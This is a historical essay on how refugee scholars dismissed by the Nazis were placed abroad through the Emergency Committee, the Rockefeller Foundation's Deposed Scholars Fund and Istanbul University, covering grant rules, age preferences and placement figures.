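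When that fell through, they turned to the Emergency Committee, and the two bodies worked together until the end of the war, according to the American Academy for Jewish Research's *Partnership with the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars*. Murrow tried to get the academy more help but failed, which he blamed on the "politics and wire-pulling" needed to bring German refugees into the country.

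On some campuses, faculty and staff helped pay for refugee scholars themselves. In 1933, 125 members of Columbia University's faculty gave almost $4,000 to a fund that supported five visiting professors, including the theologian Paul Tillich. The university did not contribute. The fund's secretary, the zoologist L. C. Dunn, also sat on the Emergency Committee's executive. At Wilson College, a small women's college in Pennsylvania, faculty and staff subscribed about $1,000 in October 1940 to support one refugee as a guest for the academic year. The college hosted seven scholars over the next five years, including Jean Perrin, a French Nobel laureate in physics.

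### Finding colleges that would ask

A scholar's chances depended heavily on American colleagues, because he could not get a grant until a university asked for him. Mathematicians had the best organized support. On 8 July 1933 Oswald Veblen of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton sent Duggan the names, locations and specialties of 27 scholars who had lost their livelihoods, and several more lists followed within days. *A Beacon of Hope* (Witherell, 2020), a history published by Duggan's former institute, reproduces an account of this campaign. It adds that Princeton University was the first to offer the Committee places, in nine fields from art and archaeology to theoretical physics.

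American mathematicians eventually brought 120 to 150 colleagues to the United States, according to Literary Hub's *The American Universities That Took in Scholars from Nazi Europe*, an extract from Laurel Leff's book. Hardly any historians came on non-quota visas with an invitation from an American institution. American historians did very little for their colleagues, and the refugees who succeeded in the United States mostly helped one another. Psychologists were organized but started late. In April 1939 their association had a list of 150 people in need, and by the end of the year its committee took credit for 12 placements.

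The Emergency Committee also sent out representatives. Elijah Bagster-Collins worked in Europe from 1933 to 1935, mainly to get information from the Academic Assistance Council about displaced scholars. Walter Kotschnig, an Austrian political scientist who had led a student relief organization in Geneva, was the Committee's main traveling representative in the United States. He had joined the League of Nations' High Commission for Refugees from Germany in 1934 with the Committee's financial backing, hoping to build "a really efficient machinery" for placing intellectuals permanently. Kotschnig thought only half of about 1,200 dismissed scholars were worth placing, and most officers of the rescue committees agreed.

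Kotschnig began a tour of American colleges in January 1936 and continued that spring to the Middle West, the Pacific coast and the South. He told his hosts what was happening to German universities and looked for openings, with mixed results. Some of the people he met were hostile to foreigners or Jews, and one request was for scholars who were "only remotely Jewish". By June he had found a professorship for himself at Smith and Mount Holyoke colleges.

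In 1939 Kotschnig told Duggan that he did not know whether he had placed a single scholar. The Botstiber Institute considers this too modest, because the contacts he built made later placements possible. That is plausible, but the institute names no placement resulting from the tour.

### The fear of competition

In May 1933 Duggan's institute warned that colleges would cause resentment if they hired refugees freely, because so many young American instructors and assistant professors had lost their jobs. Outside funding only partly resolved this problem, because the Committee also wanted colleges to keep the refugees, who would then hold regular posts after a year or two. The Committee therefore chose scholars too senior to compete for jobs with new American PhDs.

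The policy was still in force in March 1941, when Harry Lydenberg, the director of the New York Public Library, asked for two bibliographers for his Jewish division. He wanted young people who spoke English easily. Duggan replied that the Committee preferred "older men and women of academic distinction", who would not compete with younger Americans.

The grants followed this preference closely. Intrator gives the ages of the scholars from Duggan and Drury's book:

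| Age | Scholars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 30–39 | 18 | 6% |
| 40–49 | 85 | 30% |
| 50 or over | 184 | 64% |

These add up to 287, although Intrator gives the total as 277. The Botstiber Institute counts 288 placement grants, so 277 is probably a slip. The Jewish academics whom Becker and colleagues traced were 44 years old on average in 1933. People were older by the time they received a grant, which explains some of the difference but not why so few were in their thirties.

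There were exceptions. In one group of 11 grantees, five were in their thirties, and Duggan and Drury wrote that this had happened nowhere else to such a degree. They had relaxed the rule because the institution vouched for the people it had chosen. My Jewish Learning's *Jewish Refugee Scholars in America* says a number of the younger scholars the Committee helped went to Black colleges in the segregated South. Ernst Borinski, for example, taught sociology at Tougaloo in Mississippi, and Ernst Manasse taught philosophy and languages at what is now North Carolina Central University.

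The resentment the Committee feared was real. David Riesman, then a young law teacher at the University of Buffalo, heard repeated complaints that his school cared more about refugees than about its own unemployed graduates. In 1941 a writer in *Scribner's Commentator* asked whether Americans must help "the alien at the expense of our own citizens", according to Wilson College's *Edward R. Murrow*.

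Other rescuers took similar precautions. A separate committee for refugee physicians would place them only in new, full-time research positions, funded with money the host institution could not otherwise have obtained, according to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Physicians and Medical Scientists* (2011). The committee depended on universities' goodwill, so it had good reason to avoid disputes over jobs.

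Still, the Committee aided only 335 people in 12 years, fewer than 30 a year for the whole United States. Even if all of them had been young, they would have made little difference to the prospects of American PhDs, though a few Americans might have lost a particular job. The potential harm to young Europeans was much greater. Intrator points out that the preference for prestige over promise reduced their chances of getting out of Europe, and so of surviving. The Committee shared this choice with universities, which decided whom to ask for, and Leff directs much of her criticism at them.

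### Aron Freimann at the New York Public Library

A scholar could also be too old. Aron Freimann had worked for 35 years at the main library in Frankfurt, where he was director until the Nazis dismissed him in March 1933. He was one of the world's leading experts on Hebrew books. Cardinal Eugène Tisserant, the head of the Vatican Library, had cataloged manuscripts with Freimann and worked hard to get him and his wife into the United States. They arrived in 1939, when Freimann was 68.

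Joshua Bloch, who ran the Jewish division of the New York Public Library, wanted to employ Freimann but had no money to pay him. In late August, someone at the Committee's office wrote in a memo that hardly any organization was likely to give a grant for a person of about 70. Bloch applied anyway on 7 September, asking the Committee for the roughly $3,000 a year he estimated Freimann and his wife needed to live on. The Committee approved $1,000 less than a month later.

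Freimann began with a gazetteer of Hebrew printing, which the division had long planned but never started. It eventually had almost 2,000 entries, describing the first works printed in nearly every center of Hebrew printing since the fifteenth century. He also answered questions from scholars and book dealers. Lydenberg cited this work to argue for renewals, and the Committee kept paying, though it cut the grant to $750.

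Freimann needed several other sources of income. Yeshiva College in New York appointed him professor of Jewish history and literature. A rabbi and a Jewish charity fund in Detroit promised $80 a month from 1940 to 1945. With the Committee's $750, that came to $1,710 a year before any pay from Yeshiva, a little over half of what Bloch had thought Freimann needed.

The Committee supported Freimann for five years instead of the usual two. When it closed in 1945, Stein, who was still on its board, obtained the same $750 a year for Freimann from a trust fund of the Joint Distribution Committee. Freimann worked at the library until his death in June 1948.

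The library did not qualify for the grant under the Committee's own rules because it needed people for short projects and could not promise permanent jobs. The Committee made exceptions because it valued the scholarship and its good relations with Lydenberg. Duggan wrote on a memo about another of the library's requests in 1941, "OK as long as they get the money. We want to help the library."

This flexibility was risky for Franz Rapp, a theater historian from Munich. The Nazis had dismissed him from his museum post in 1936 and held him for a month in the Dachau concentration camp. In 1941 the library asked for $1,200 to employ him on its theater collection. Southern Methodist University in Texas was also very interested in him, but it could not guarantee to match a grant, and neither institution could promise him a permanent job. Duggan and Drury decided not to negotiate with another institution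 because Lydenberg had been sympathetic to their scholars in the past.

The Committee renewed Rapp's grant in 1942 and 1943 but refused to in 1944. Duggan then wrote to theater departments across the country without success. Rapp eventually became a professor at Howard University, a Black university in Washington, but the Committee's file on him ends in August 1944 with no prospect of a job. Southern Methodist might not have kept him either, but the Committee had not tried to find out, out of loyalty to a helpful host.

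### New rules after 1938

In 1938 the Committee opened its program to scholars from other countries that the Nazis took over, and changed "German" in its name to "Foreign". Fifty-three Austrians sought its help. Demand rose much faster than donations. The average grant fell by almost two-thirds, from $1,856.67 in 1933–34 to $646.43 in 1944–45, so host institutions or other donors had to pay more of the salary.

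A 1939 proposal was to place refugees in libraries and laboratories instead of teaching posts, so that they could continue their research without getting in the way of young faculty members. Few institutions tried this. One difficulty was status. Bloch worried that the Committee's members would not consider even a great research library equal to a college.

The Committee at first gave money only to institutions. It later added fellowships, which went mainly to artists and writers, who might have no university to apply on their behalf. A subcommittee also considered whether to aid Japanese scholars.

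After 1940 the Committee also served as the central exchange for information and advice about displaced scholars in the United States. By then scholars, universities and a growing number of relief bodies were writing to one another, and the Committee's office could tell them who was available and who else might help. The Rockefeller Foundation depended on the Committee to find permanent jobs for scholars in its own wartime program, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Refugee Scholar Program*.

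Because the Committee had preferred older people, many of its scholars were nearing retirement age toward the end, and they had spent too little time in American jobs to earn much of a pension. A subcommittee discussed whether to provide pensions for them after the Committee closed. Stein's arrangement solved the problem for Freimann. But soon after Sachs turned seventy in 1951, the New York Public Library found that it could no longer pay him and that he had never been in its pension plan. A colleague appealed to the Oberlaender Trust, which had supplemented some of the Committee's grants, but Intrator found no reply in the files.

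### What 335 out of 6,000 means

About 6,000 people appealed to the Committee, and it granted aid to 335, or 5.6 percent. These figures don't show that the Committee rescued only that proportion, or that the other 94 percent were left to the Nazis.

The 6,000 included "professional persons" as well as scholars, and many of them were never eligible for an academic grant. Even an eligible scholar could get one only if a university applied, so the Committee did not consider and reject all 5,665 people who went without a grant. It referred many people to other organizations, and some found posts through friends or on their own. According to My Jewish Learning, about 2,000 European academics reached the United States as refugees, roughly six times the number who received grants from the Committee.

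Some of the 335 were already out of danger when they received a grant. Leo Oppenheim, an expert on ancient Mesopotamia, had been in New York for two months when the library asked for $150 so that he could catalog its cuneiform tablets. The money helped him return to his profession. Other grants also got scholars out of Europe. Sachs left Paris for his New York post in 1937, three years before the German army arrived.

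Counts of the people helped also differ. The Botstiber Institute's figure of 288 placement grants is 47 lower than 335, and the later fellowships may explain the difference. Padover writes in a review that 613 scholars "were saved and brought to this country", but Intrator gives 613 as the number of Committee files counted in 1945, 582 on men and 31 on women. A file could record only an inquiry or a referral, so 335 is the safer number for people who received money.

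Neither Intrator nor the New York Public Library's guide gives the number of the 335 who kept permanent posts. The early international totals don't show this either. One of them, in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Aiding the Exiles*, counts more than 400 emigrated scholars in work, roughly 180 of them placed permanently, but it covers every country and relief body.

Intrator's eight library scholars had very different careers after their first grants. Oppenheim joined the University of Chicago and became editor in chief of its Assyrian dictionary. Roman Jakobson, a linguist whose first American job was a five-month project funded equally by the library and the Committee, went on to Columbia, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Karl Weigl, a well-known composer in Vienna, held six teaching jobs in ten years and died in 1949. Kathi Meyer-Baer, a musicologist, lost her place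 when the library did not ask to renew her grant, and continued her research without a post. The library was an unusual host because it never promised anyone a permanent post, so the Committee's scholars at universities probably did better on average.

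## The Rockefeller Foundation's fund for deposed scholars, 1933–1939

### Research instead of relief

The Rockefeller Foundation matched many of the Emergency Committee's grants and also ran its own program for dismissed academics. It began setting aside money for a Special Research Aid Fund for Deposed Scholars on 12 May 1933, five weeks after the Civil Service Law.

The fund for deposed scholars was an unusual step for the Foundation. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Foundation's experience in the First World War had led it to decide against taking on large-scale relief again. By the 1930s it spent its money mainly on public health and research. The Center's *Root Causes, Not Relief* presents the scholar program as a response that the rise of fascism forced on the Foundation.

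Paying for research was the Foundation's ordinary business, so it reconciled the fund with its policy by treating the dismissals as a problem for research. In the foreword to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1933* (1933), its president, Max Mason, described the emergency as the displacement of eminent scholars "for political reasons" and the interruption of their scientific work, without mentioning Germany or Jews.

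The trustees had responded to the Depression in a similar way a month earlier. They made $1.5 million available to a special committee, which paid mainly for studies of government recovery programs and for experts to advise the people running them.

Raymond Fosdick, who had succeeded Mason in 1936, wrote in the *President's Review for 1940* (Fosdick 1940) that many of the dismissed scholars had held Foundation fellowships or research grants. The Foundation had also supported the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran many of Germany's leading research institutes, and institutes of psychiatry in Munich and inorganic chemistry in Göttingen. Its officers therefore knew the work of many of the people whom relief committees were trying to place.

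They could also adapt an existing procedure. According to the Foundation's *President's Review* for 1936, a young researcher could not apply for an ordinary fellowship himself. His superior had to propose him, and to keep a fellowship abroad from turning into emigration, the Foundation usually wanted an assurance that a post would be waiting in his own country. After April 1933 a German fellow, his superior or both might be out of work. The Deposed Scholars Fund still required an institution to apply and a job to be waiting, but the job now had to be abroad.

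### How a grant worked

A university or research institute that wanted a scholar first had to negotiate with him. The Rockefeller Foundation wrote in its report for 1938 that it was "not concerned until the institution makes an application for aid". If it approved the application, it paid part of his salary, typically half, according to the Archive Center. The money went to the institution because the Foundation did not make gifts or loans to individuals.

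In 1938 the Rockefeller Foundation described one year of aid as normal and two or three as exceptional, but in 1939 it described one to three years as the usual range. Its grants in those two years ranged from $450 to $7,000, with the largest spread over three years. The longer grants usually tapered so that the university could take over the salary with as little disruption to its budget as possible.

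Suppose a university hired a professor at $4,000 a year and the Foundation had $4,500 to give over three years. If the Foundation paid $1,500 each year, the university would pay $2,500 a year and then $4,000 once the grant ended. If the Foundation instead paid $2,000, $1,500 and then $1,000, the university's share would rise from $2,000 to $2,500, $3,000 and finally $4,000. The last increase would be $1,000 instead of $1,500, and the university would have got used to finding more money each year.

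The Foundation already used tapering grants when it wanted to withdraw from a field. Its *Annual Report 1934* (1934) describes such grants to anthropology departments and schools of social work. The Foundation had expected universities to take over the cost of their social work schools, but the Depression increased the demands on the schools just when the universities had the least money to spare, so the Foundation had to make supplementary grants.

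The Foundation sometimes had to support displaced scholars more than once. Of the 59 grants it made in 1938 and 1939, 11 were for people it had helped before. Often the university needed more time to find the whole salary. In other cases the scholar was moving to a more secure or suitable job.

The most demanding condition was a permanent post, though the Foundation's wording of it varied. Mason wrote in 1933 that the solution was still "on a temporary basis". By 1936 the Foundation was contributing where permanent employment seemed strongly probable. In 1938 it required "a practical certainty", with rare exceptions. In its report for 1939, however, it wrote only that most institutions had given "reasonable assurance".

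None of these phrases describes a contract. Like the Emergency Committee, the Foundation could enforce a university's promise only by stopping its payments, which would have hurt the scholar. It kept paying in the case of Curt Sachs at New York University.

### Whom the terms favored

The terms left most of the choosing to universities, which saved the Foundation a great deal of work. It declined 920 applications of all kinds in 1936, and would have had many more to read if it had invited every displaced scholar in Europe to apply. The universities' choices also gave the Foundation useful evidence, since a department willing to pay half a scholar's salary at first and all of it later presumably thought well of the scholar.

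That evidence was weaker when the Emergency Committee paid the other half of the salary. A university then showed its commitment mainly by promising to keep the scholar.

A university was likely to promise a salary three years ahead only to a scholar it already wanted. This was usually someone who had an international reputation or friends in the department, and who worked in a subject the university needed to teach. An equally good scholar who was unknown abroad could not apply. A poor college might badly want him but be unable to promise the salary.

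Unlike the Academic Assistance Council, the Foundation took no account of need in its published conditions. A scholar already safe in London had the same claim as one still in Berlin if the same university asked for them, although the one in London was easier to interview.

The Foundation helped pay for the 1936 *List of Displaced German Scholars*, which gave universities more names to consider. But a name and a specialty on a list were a much weaker recommendation than one from a colleague who had worked with the person.

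The Archive Center names Leo Szilard and Thomas Mann among the people the fund helped. Mann was a novelist, hardly a displaced scholar in the usual sense, but he was world-famous, and a program that waited for requests from universities was likely to help famous people.

### The money and the scholars

An early total, which the League of Nations' High Commissioner for refugees published and JTA's *Reveal Exiles Assisted by Rockefeller* repeated, put the Foundation's grants at $340,000. The Foundation's own reports give these later totals:

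| By the end of | Scholars aided | Total | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 151 | $532,181 | Grants made |
| 1938 | 168 | $675,000 | Money appropriated |
| 1939 | 199 | $775,000 | Money appropriated |

The Foundation's average cost per scholar was $3,524 up to 1936 and $3,894 over the whole period. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the Foundation might not have spent everything it appropriated. Both figures are a little less than the value of two of the Emergency Committee's early one-year grants.

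The Foundation took on most of the scholars in the first few years. It apparently added none in 1937, since the 17 new scholars it counted in 1938 account for the whole increase since the end of 1936. The number of new scholars rose to 31 in 1939, after Germany had annexed Austria and broken up Czechoslovakia. Of the final 199, 167 came from Germany, 17 from Austria, six from Italy, five from Czechoslovakia, two from Spain and one each from Poland and Hungary.

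Social scientists were the largest group, with 74 of the 199 scholars. Another 44 worked in the medical sciences, 43 in the natural sciences and 37 in the humanities, and the Foundation left one unclassified. Medical scientists made up 22 percent of the total, compared with nearly a third of those dismissed in the first wave. In 1938 the Foundation made 14 of its 21 grants in the social sciences and none in medicine. Since universities requested the grants, these figures probably reflect what they wanted to teach at least as much as the Foundation's preferences.

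The fund was small by the Foundation's standards. In 1939 it received $100,000 out of total appropriations of $10.2 million, or about 1 percent. In 1936 alone the Foundation and a sister organization had supported about 700 ordinary fellowships for roughly $1.21 million, more than twice what the Deposed Scholars Fund had granted since it opened.

Critics have called the Foundation's refugee programs too limited and too elitist. The Archive Center answers that American immigration quotas prevented the Foundation from bringing in more people. This defense is weak for most of the 1930s, when the German quota was not full and some professors could get non-quota visas.

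The tighter limit was probably the shortage of universities willing to promise permanent jobs. The Foundation could have helped more people by paying whole salaries or accepting more temporary posts, but fewer of them would have ended up with permanent jobs.

### The 99 permanent posts

About $500,000 of the $775,000 went to American institutions. According to Fosdick, the Foundation helped 122 scholars find places in the United States, and 99 of them (81 percent) had permanent positions by the end of 1939. The Foundation spent about $4,100 per scholar placed, or $5,050 per permanent post.

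Fosdick also wrote that only seven of the whole group had "failed to measure up to expectations". He did not define the expectations, and he left out people who had died, taken up other work or moved to another country. Subtracting the 99 and the seven leaves 16 people, some of whom belonged to the groups he left out. Others may still have been in temporary jobs.

Some of the 99 had held their posts only briefly. At least 19 of the 122 received their first grant in 1939. Fosdick probably counted several of these as permanent because a university had promised to keep them, though no one could yet know whether it would.

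Even so, 81 percent is a very good result for people who had lost their careers. Only about a quarter of the scholars on the 1936 list appeared to have permanent posts when it came out, but the difference doesn't measure what the money achieved. The Foundation chose scholars because a university expected to keep them, which partly explains their high rate of permanent employment. The 1936 figure also covers the whole world and comes from three years earlier, when many scholars were still looking for posts.

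If American universities would have given permanent posts to 70 of the 122 scholars without any help, the grants produced 29 extra posts, at about $17,000 each. If the universities would have hired none of them, the grants produced all 99, at $5,050 each. The permanence rate is 81 percent in both cases. The true figure was probably somewhere in between, because in the Depression a department could want a scholar and still have no money for him, but the most famous scholars would have had other offers.

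The rate also covers only the United States. Fosdick gave no count of permanent posts for the 77 scholars who went to other countries. The Foundation had made grants to institutions in France, Belgium and Norway as late as 1938 and 1939, and Germany invaded all three countries in 1940. Permanent jobs in Paris and Chicago both met the fund's conditions, but the one in Paris turned out to be much less safe. Fosdick wrote that year that some of the scholars rescued since 1933 were in extreme danger.

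### Payments to German institutions

While the Foundation was helping universities abroad hire dismissed scholars, it was still paying some of the German institutions that had dismissed them. In 1933 it paid the University of Breslau $50,000 and Göttingen $39,165 for land and buildings. Leipzig received $10,820 and the German School of Politics in Berlin $15,000. These are totals for the calendar year, so the Foundation may have paid some of the money before the Civil Service Law.

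The Foundation continued to fund German institutions in 1934. The Notgemeinschaft der Deutschen Wissenschaft, the main German body for funding research, received the most, $39,575. The Institute for Psychiatric Research in Munich received $15,370. The Foundation paid smaller sums to Leipzig, Göttingen, an economics institute in Kiel, the Prussian State Library, a Latin dictionary in Munich and a foundation in Dresden. Göttingen had by then lost Max Born, Emmy Noether and James Franck.

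These payments total about $99,000. That was less than 1 percent of what the Foundation paid out in 1934, but about two-thirds of what the Deposed Scholars Fund granted in an average year up to 1936.

The Foundation noted in its report for 1934 that many of the year's payments met commitments from earlier years, which partly explains the payments to these eight German bodies. None of the eight appears in its list of new appropriations for 1934, so the Foundation was paying what it had already promised, though it may have made some of those promises in 1933, after Hitler took power.

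In 1939 the Foundation paid the University of Freiburg $4,884 for research in neuropsychiatry. The grant's reference number begins with 37, which appears to be the year of approval in the Foundation's accounts. If so, the grant was a new commitment to a German university, made four years after the dismissals began, and not the fulfillment of an older promise.

The most likely reason is that the Foundation chose its projects by subject. Mental health had been its main interest in medicine since 1933, and its accounts for 1939 list similar work in Leiden, Oslo, Helsinki and Lund. Fosdick said the Foundation had long tried to work "regardless of flags or boundary lines". Officers who believed in that principle would have been reluctant to punish a laboratory for the acts of its government.

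By 1937 this argument was weak in Germany's case. The Foundation was judging the science on its merits, but the government had already removed many of the scientists for other reasons, so a grant to Freiburg could support only people whom the Nazis had allowed to stay.

A more serious accusation is that the Foundation funded German eugenicists. Philanthropy Daily, an American opinion site, calls this aid the Foundation's "most notorious gaffe" and says that one recipient had taught Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor. But the site dates the aid to before 1933, so its account does not support a charge about the period of the Deposed Scholars Fund.

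The Foundation continued some payments in related fields. In 1934, besides the Munich institute, it was still supporting a study of the German population through an earlier $25,000 appropriation to the Notgemeinschaft. The accounting entry alone does not establish whether the researchers used the money for eugenics.

### The vote to close the fund

The fund was busier in 1939 than it had been for at least two years. It made 38 grants worth $116,010, and 26 of the 30 institutions that received them were American. At the end of the year, four months into the war, the Foundation voted to discontinue the fund, citing "the widespread interruption of academic careers throughout the world". It would consider future cases within its regular programs.

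The Foundation had closed its special fund for the Depression in the same way at the end of 1934, by moving much of the work into its ordinary budget. For displaced scholars, such a move could mean more competition, because a university that wanted to hire a refugee economist would now be asking for money that the Foundation might also spend on any other social science project.

Some help continued after the vote. The Archive Center dates aid to deposed scholars up to 1945 and counts 303 people in all the Foundation's refugee programs, including 89 in the separate emergency program that began in 1940. The other 214 are 15 more than the fund had helped when it closed. The Foundation probably helped most of those 15 through its regular programs after the vote.

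## Placing scholars as a group: Istanbul and the University in Exile

The Emergency Committee and the Rockefeller Foundation waited for a university to ask for a particular scholar. In 1933 two other rescuers placed whole groups instead. On 6 July Philipp Schwartz, a pathologist who had fled from Frankfurt, met the Turkish minister of education in Ankara and secured about 30 professorships at a single university, more than the number of scholars the Emergency Committee aided in an average year. In October the economist Alvin Johnson opened a new graduate school in New York and staffed it with refugees from Germany.

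### The Notgemeinschaft

Schwartz had escaped to Zurich, where his wife's parents lived, shortly before the Civil Service Law. According to Refugee History's *Jewish Academic Solidarity in Turkish Exile*, he set up an advice office there with three other German professors, including the physicist Max Born. It soon became the Notgemeinschaft Deutscher Wissenschaftler im Ausland, or Emergency Association of German Scholars Abroad, which was separate from the research funder in Germany with a similar name. The founders were displaced scholars themselves and knew many of the people who needed work, but they had no posts to offer.

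Mustafa Kemal Atatürk's government was remaking Turkey on Western lines and thought that the country's one university, the Darülfünun in Istanbul, was not helping. In 1932 Albert Malche, a professor of education from Geneva, wrote a critical report on it. The historian Martin Strohmeier notes in Kubaseck and Seufert's *Deutsche Wissenschaftler im türkischen Exil* (2016) that Turkish scholars had made similar criticisms years earlier. The government wanted an outside report because no one could accuse a foreigner of taking sides in a local quarrel.

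Malche first looked for professors in Belgium and France but found little interest, though the pay was far above Turkish salaries. Accounts differ on how he came to work with Schwartz. Andic and Reisman (2007), in *Migration and Transfer of Knowledge*, write that Malche, a close friend of Schwartz's father-in-law, made the contact. Forschung Frankfurt's *Philipp Schwartz Der vergessene Retter* (2014) traces the contact to a postcard of 30 May 1933 from Josef Messinger, a preacher to the Jewish community in Bern, after which Schwartz himself contacted Malche. The second account is probably better, since it relies on a dated document.

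### Thirty chairs in a day

Schwartz brought a set of CVs to Ankara, where he and the minister, Reşit Galip, compared them with Galip's list of vacant chairs for seven or nine hours, depending on the account. Every name they agreed on came from the Notgemeinschaft. Schwartz had hoped for three posts, according to Physics Today's *The unlikely haven for 1930s German scientists* (2018).

The formal offers followed over the summer. We Refugees Archive's *Appointment as professor of Fritz Neumark to the academic chair in Istanbul* records that Malche wrote to Neumark, an economist in Frankfurt, in September, offering him the chair of "Social Hygiene and Statistics". Neumark went, although the chair sounds like a poor match, and he published Turkish textbooks on economic theory, trade and income tax. Courses began on 5 November, four months after the meeting. By the end of the year, 42 German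 academics were working in Istanbul.

So many chairs were vacant because the Turkish government was dismissing their holders. On 31 July it closed the Darülfünun, and the next day it opened Istanbul University in its place. Andic and Reisman write that 157 of the 240 professors lost their jobs. Strohmeier counts 92 dismissal letters, and Regine Erichsen, another contributor to Kubaseck and Seufert, gives 97. The two lower figures are close to each other and probably nearer the truth.

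Some of these professors were poor teachers with better-paid work elsewhere. Others had been leading members of an opposition party that had since closed, or had declined to endorse the official theory of Turkish history. The Germans, who had lost their posts in a political purge, were now filling posts left vacant by another. Strohmeier sees a certain tragedy in this but stresses that the two purges were very different.

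British and American rescuers took great care not to put refugees in competition with local academics, but Turkey dismissed local academics before hiring refugees. Many of the Turkish academics who remained resented the newcomers. Foreigners held 40 of the 62 full chairs, and the Germans earned on average twice as much as the university's rector. Some brought their own assistants, which worried young Turkish scholars, and Turkish doctors lost patients to the German physicians.

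Ernst Hirsch, a commercial lawyer from Frankfurt, thought envy was the main reason for the attacks. In the memoir excerpted in We Refugees Archive's *Impressions of Ernst Hirsch about the recruited professors in Istanbul*, he adds that the gap in pay was smaller than it looked, because Turkish professors, unlike the foreigners, could earn money outside the university.

The high salaries and ranks were meant to attract scholars. Erichsen writes that many of the Germans accepted only because Turkey was offering full chairs to people who had been lecturers at home. Hirsch was 31 and had never held a professorship. The Emergency Committee gave nearly two-thirds of its grants to people aged 50 or over, so it probably would not have supported him.

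### What the contracts required

The Turkish government wanted the Germans to train their own replacements. Contracts usually ran for five years, and the 1933 contracts required the professor to "do his utmost to teach in Turkish after the third year", a clause that Hirsch says was entirely new for foreign experts in Turkey. Seventeen German scholars had taught at the Darülfünun during the First World War without being asked to learn Turkish.

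The fullest surviving example is the 1936 contract of Erich Auerbach, a scholar of Romance literature who wrote his best-known book, *Mimesis*, in Istanbul. Etker (2016), in *Dr.jur. et phil. Erich Auerbach'ın İstanbul Üniversitesi ile Sözleşmeleri*, prints it in Turkish and French. Auerbach had to:

- try to learn Turkish within three years;
- write a textbook for Turkish students in the same period and help with its Turkish edition;
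- train secondary-school teachers without extra pay, and help with public lectures;
- stay out of politics and business, make no propaganda for a foreign government, and take no other post with a foreign institution.

In return he received 450 Turkish lira a month after nearly all taxes, rising to 500 if the contract was renewed, and 1,750 lira for moving his household. He would get the same sum again if he left after five years. If he fell ill, his salary would continue for six months. If he died, his family would receive six months' pay, unless he had killed himself. That year the rector said the university was setting new salaries at 450 to 500 lira to narrow the gap between foreign and Turkish professors.

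Hirsch took the language clause seriously. After six months he could read Turkish newspapers and statutes with a dictionary, but he could not lecture freely until he had begun to dream in Turkish. According to We Refugees Archive's *About Ernst Hirsch's efforts to learn and use the Turkish language*, he gave up his interpreter in November 1936, at the start of his fourth year.

Most of his colleagues were slower. Turkish critics complained for years that the foreigners still used interpreters, published no textbooks and trained no successors. None of the émigrés in Auerbach's department taught in Turkish, and his textbook came out in 1944, about five years late. The university still renewed his contract in 1941, changing only his pay. It had no one to replace him, because training a successor took longer than five years.

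Others did what the government had hoped. According to Namal's *Ord. Prof. Dr. Philipp Schwartz (1894-1977)*, Schwartz took the chair of pathology himself, held it for 19 years and published eight textbooks in Turkish. Erichsen credits Hirsch with shaping Turkish law and Neumark with shaping the tax system. She thinks the philosopher Hans Reichenbach had almost no lasting influence, because his students could hardly follow him. His successor taught the history of philosophy and did much better.

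### How many went, and how many stayed

Estimates of the number of people who found refuge in Turkey range from about 50 to 1,000, because they count different groups.

| Source | Who it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Jewish academics dismissed in Germany who were at Istanbul University at any time from 1934 to 1945 | 51 |
| Andic and Reisman | "Eminent intellectuals" | About 190 |
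| Erichsen, in Kubaseck and Seufert | Academics appointed by the Turkish state | 300 |
| Refugee History | German-speaking experts of all kinds | About 800 |
| Erichsen, in Kubaseck and Seufert | The 300 academics, their technical staff and all their families | About 1,000 |

The lowest figure leaves out political refugees without Jewish ancestry, Austrians who had not worked in Germany, and everyone employed only in Ankara. The highest includes refugees among the nurses, laboratory technicians and craftsmen whom Turkey hired along with the professors. Placing a group had the advantage of helping these people, since no British or American academic committee could have done much for them.

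Sources also disagree about how long people stayed. Refugee History writes that most soon moved on to Britain or the United States. The International Institute of Social History says most extended their contracts until the end of the war, and Qantara's *"Haymatloz" in Istanbul and Ankara* gives a typical stay of 6 to 15 years. Becker and colleagues found 36 of the dismissed Jewish academics in the whole of Turkey in January 1945, so at least 15 of the 51 who had been at Istanbul University had left or died by then. A majority may still have stayed through the war. By 1949 most of the émigrés had gone.

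Working conditions drove some of the scholars away. Turkish customs officers confiscated 18 boxes of laboratory equipment from the physicist Arthur von Hippel, who then tried to build instruments from what he found in the bazaars. He left for Copenhagen in 1934. The astronomer Erwin Finlay Freundlich founded an observatory in Istanbul but moved to Prague in 1937, and had to flee again when Germany took over Czechoslovakia.

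A post at a better-known university could be less safe than one in Istanbul. Hirsch had turned down an offer from Amsterdam, which Germany occupied in 1940. Turkey stayed neutral for most of the war, and its government resisted German pressure to dismiss the refugees. Turkey interned many German citizens when it broke off relations with Germany in 1944, but most of the émigré professors kept their jobs.

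The refugee scholars were never secure in Turkey. Turkish law closed many occupations to foreigners, and a refugee's right to live in the country depended on his state job. In 1939 Refik Saydam said on behalf of the government that foreign Jews could not settle in Turkey, except for experts employed by the state, and that these experts had to leave when their contracts ended. By then Germany had stripped many of the scholars of their citizenship. Turkish officials wrote "haymatloz", from the German word for stateless, in their residence permits.

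Scholars with the least secure contracts were the most vulnerable. Fritz Rudolf Kraus, a young expert on ancient Mesopotamia, came in 1937 on a ten-month contract at Istanbul's archaeological museums. His former teacher Benno Landsberger had arranged it from Ankara. When Kraus ran short of money in 1940, he borrowed from a fund that Schwartz had set up with monthly contributions from the German professors. Most of the donors did not know who received the money. Kraus repaid the loan after Landsberger helped him get a second job.

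In 1948 members of the Turkish parliament attacked the foreign professors in Ankara, accusing some of them of spreading communist propaganda, and abolished the posts of four émigrés. Landsberger was not one of the four, but he left for Chicago that year, and Kraus went to Vienna in 1949, according to Willert (2026).

### The List of Displaced German Scholars

Istanbul could not take everyone, and the Notgemeinschaft kept looking for posts elsewhere. Fritz Demuth succeeded Schwartz as its head. By November 1936 he was in London, where he and Walter Adams discussed a large study of refugees with an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation. They hoped the study would also give some displaced scholars temporary work, according to a letter from Adams in the Academic Assistance Council's *Society for the Protection of Science and Learning* (1936) file.

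That autumn the Notgemeinschaft published the *List of Displaced German Scholars* in London, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Universities anywhere could search the 125-page book for candidates. The relief committees had been exchanging lists of names for at least two years, and Walter Kotschnig had worked with the Academic Assistance Council to keep the lists up to date. The book probably drew on them.

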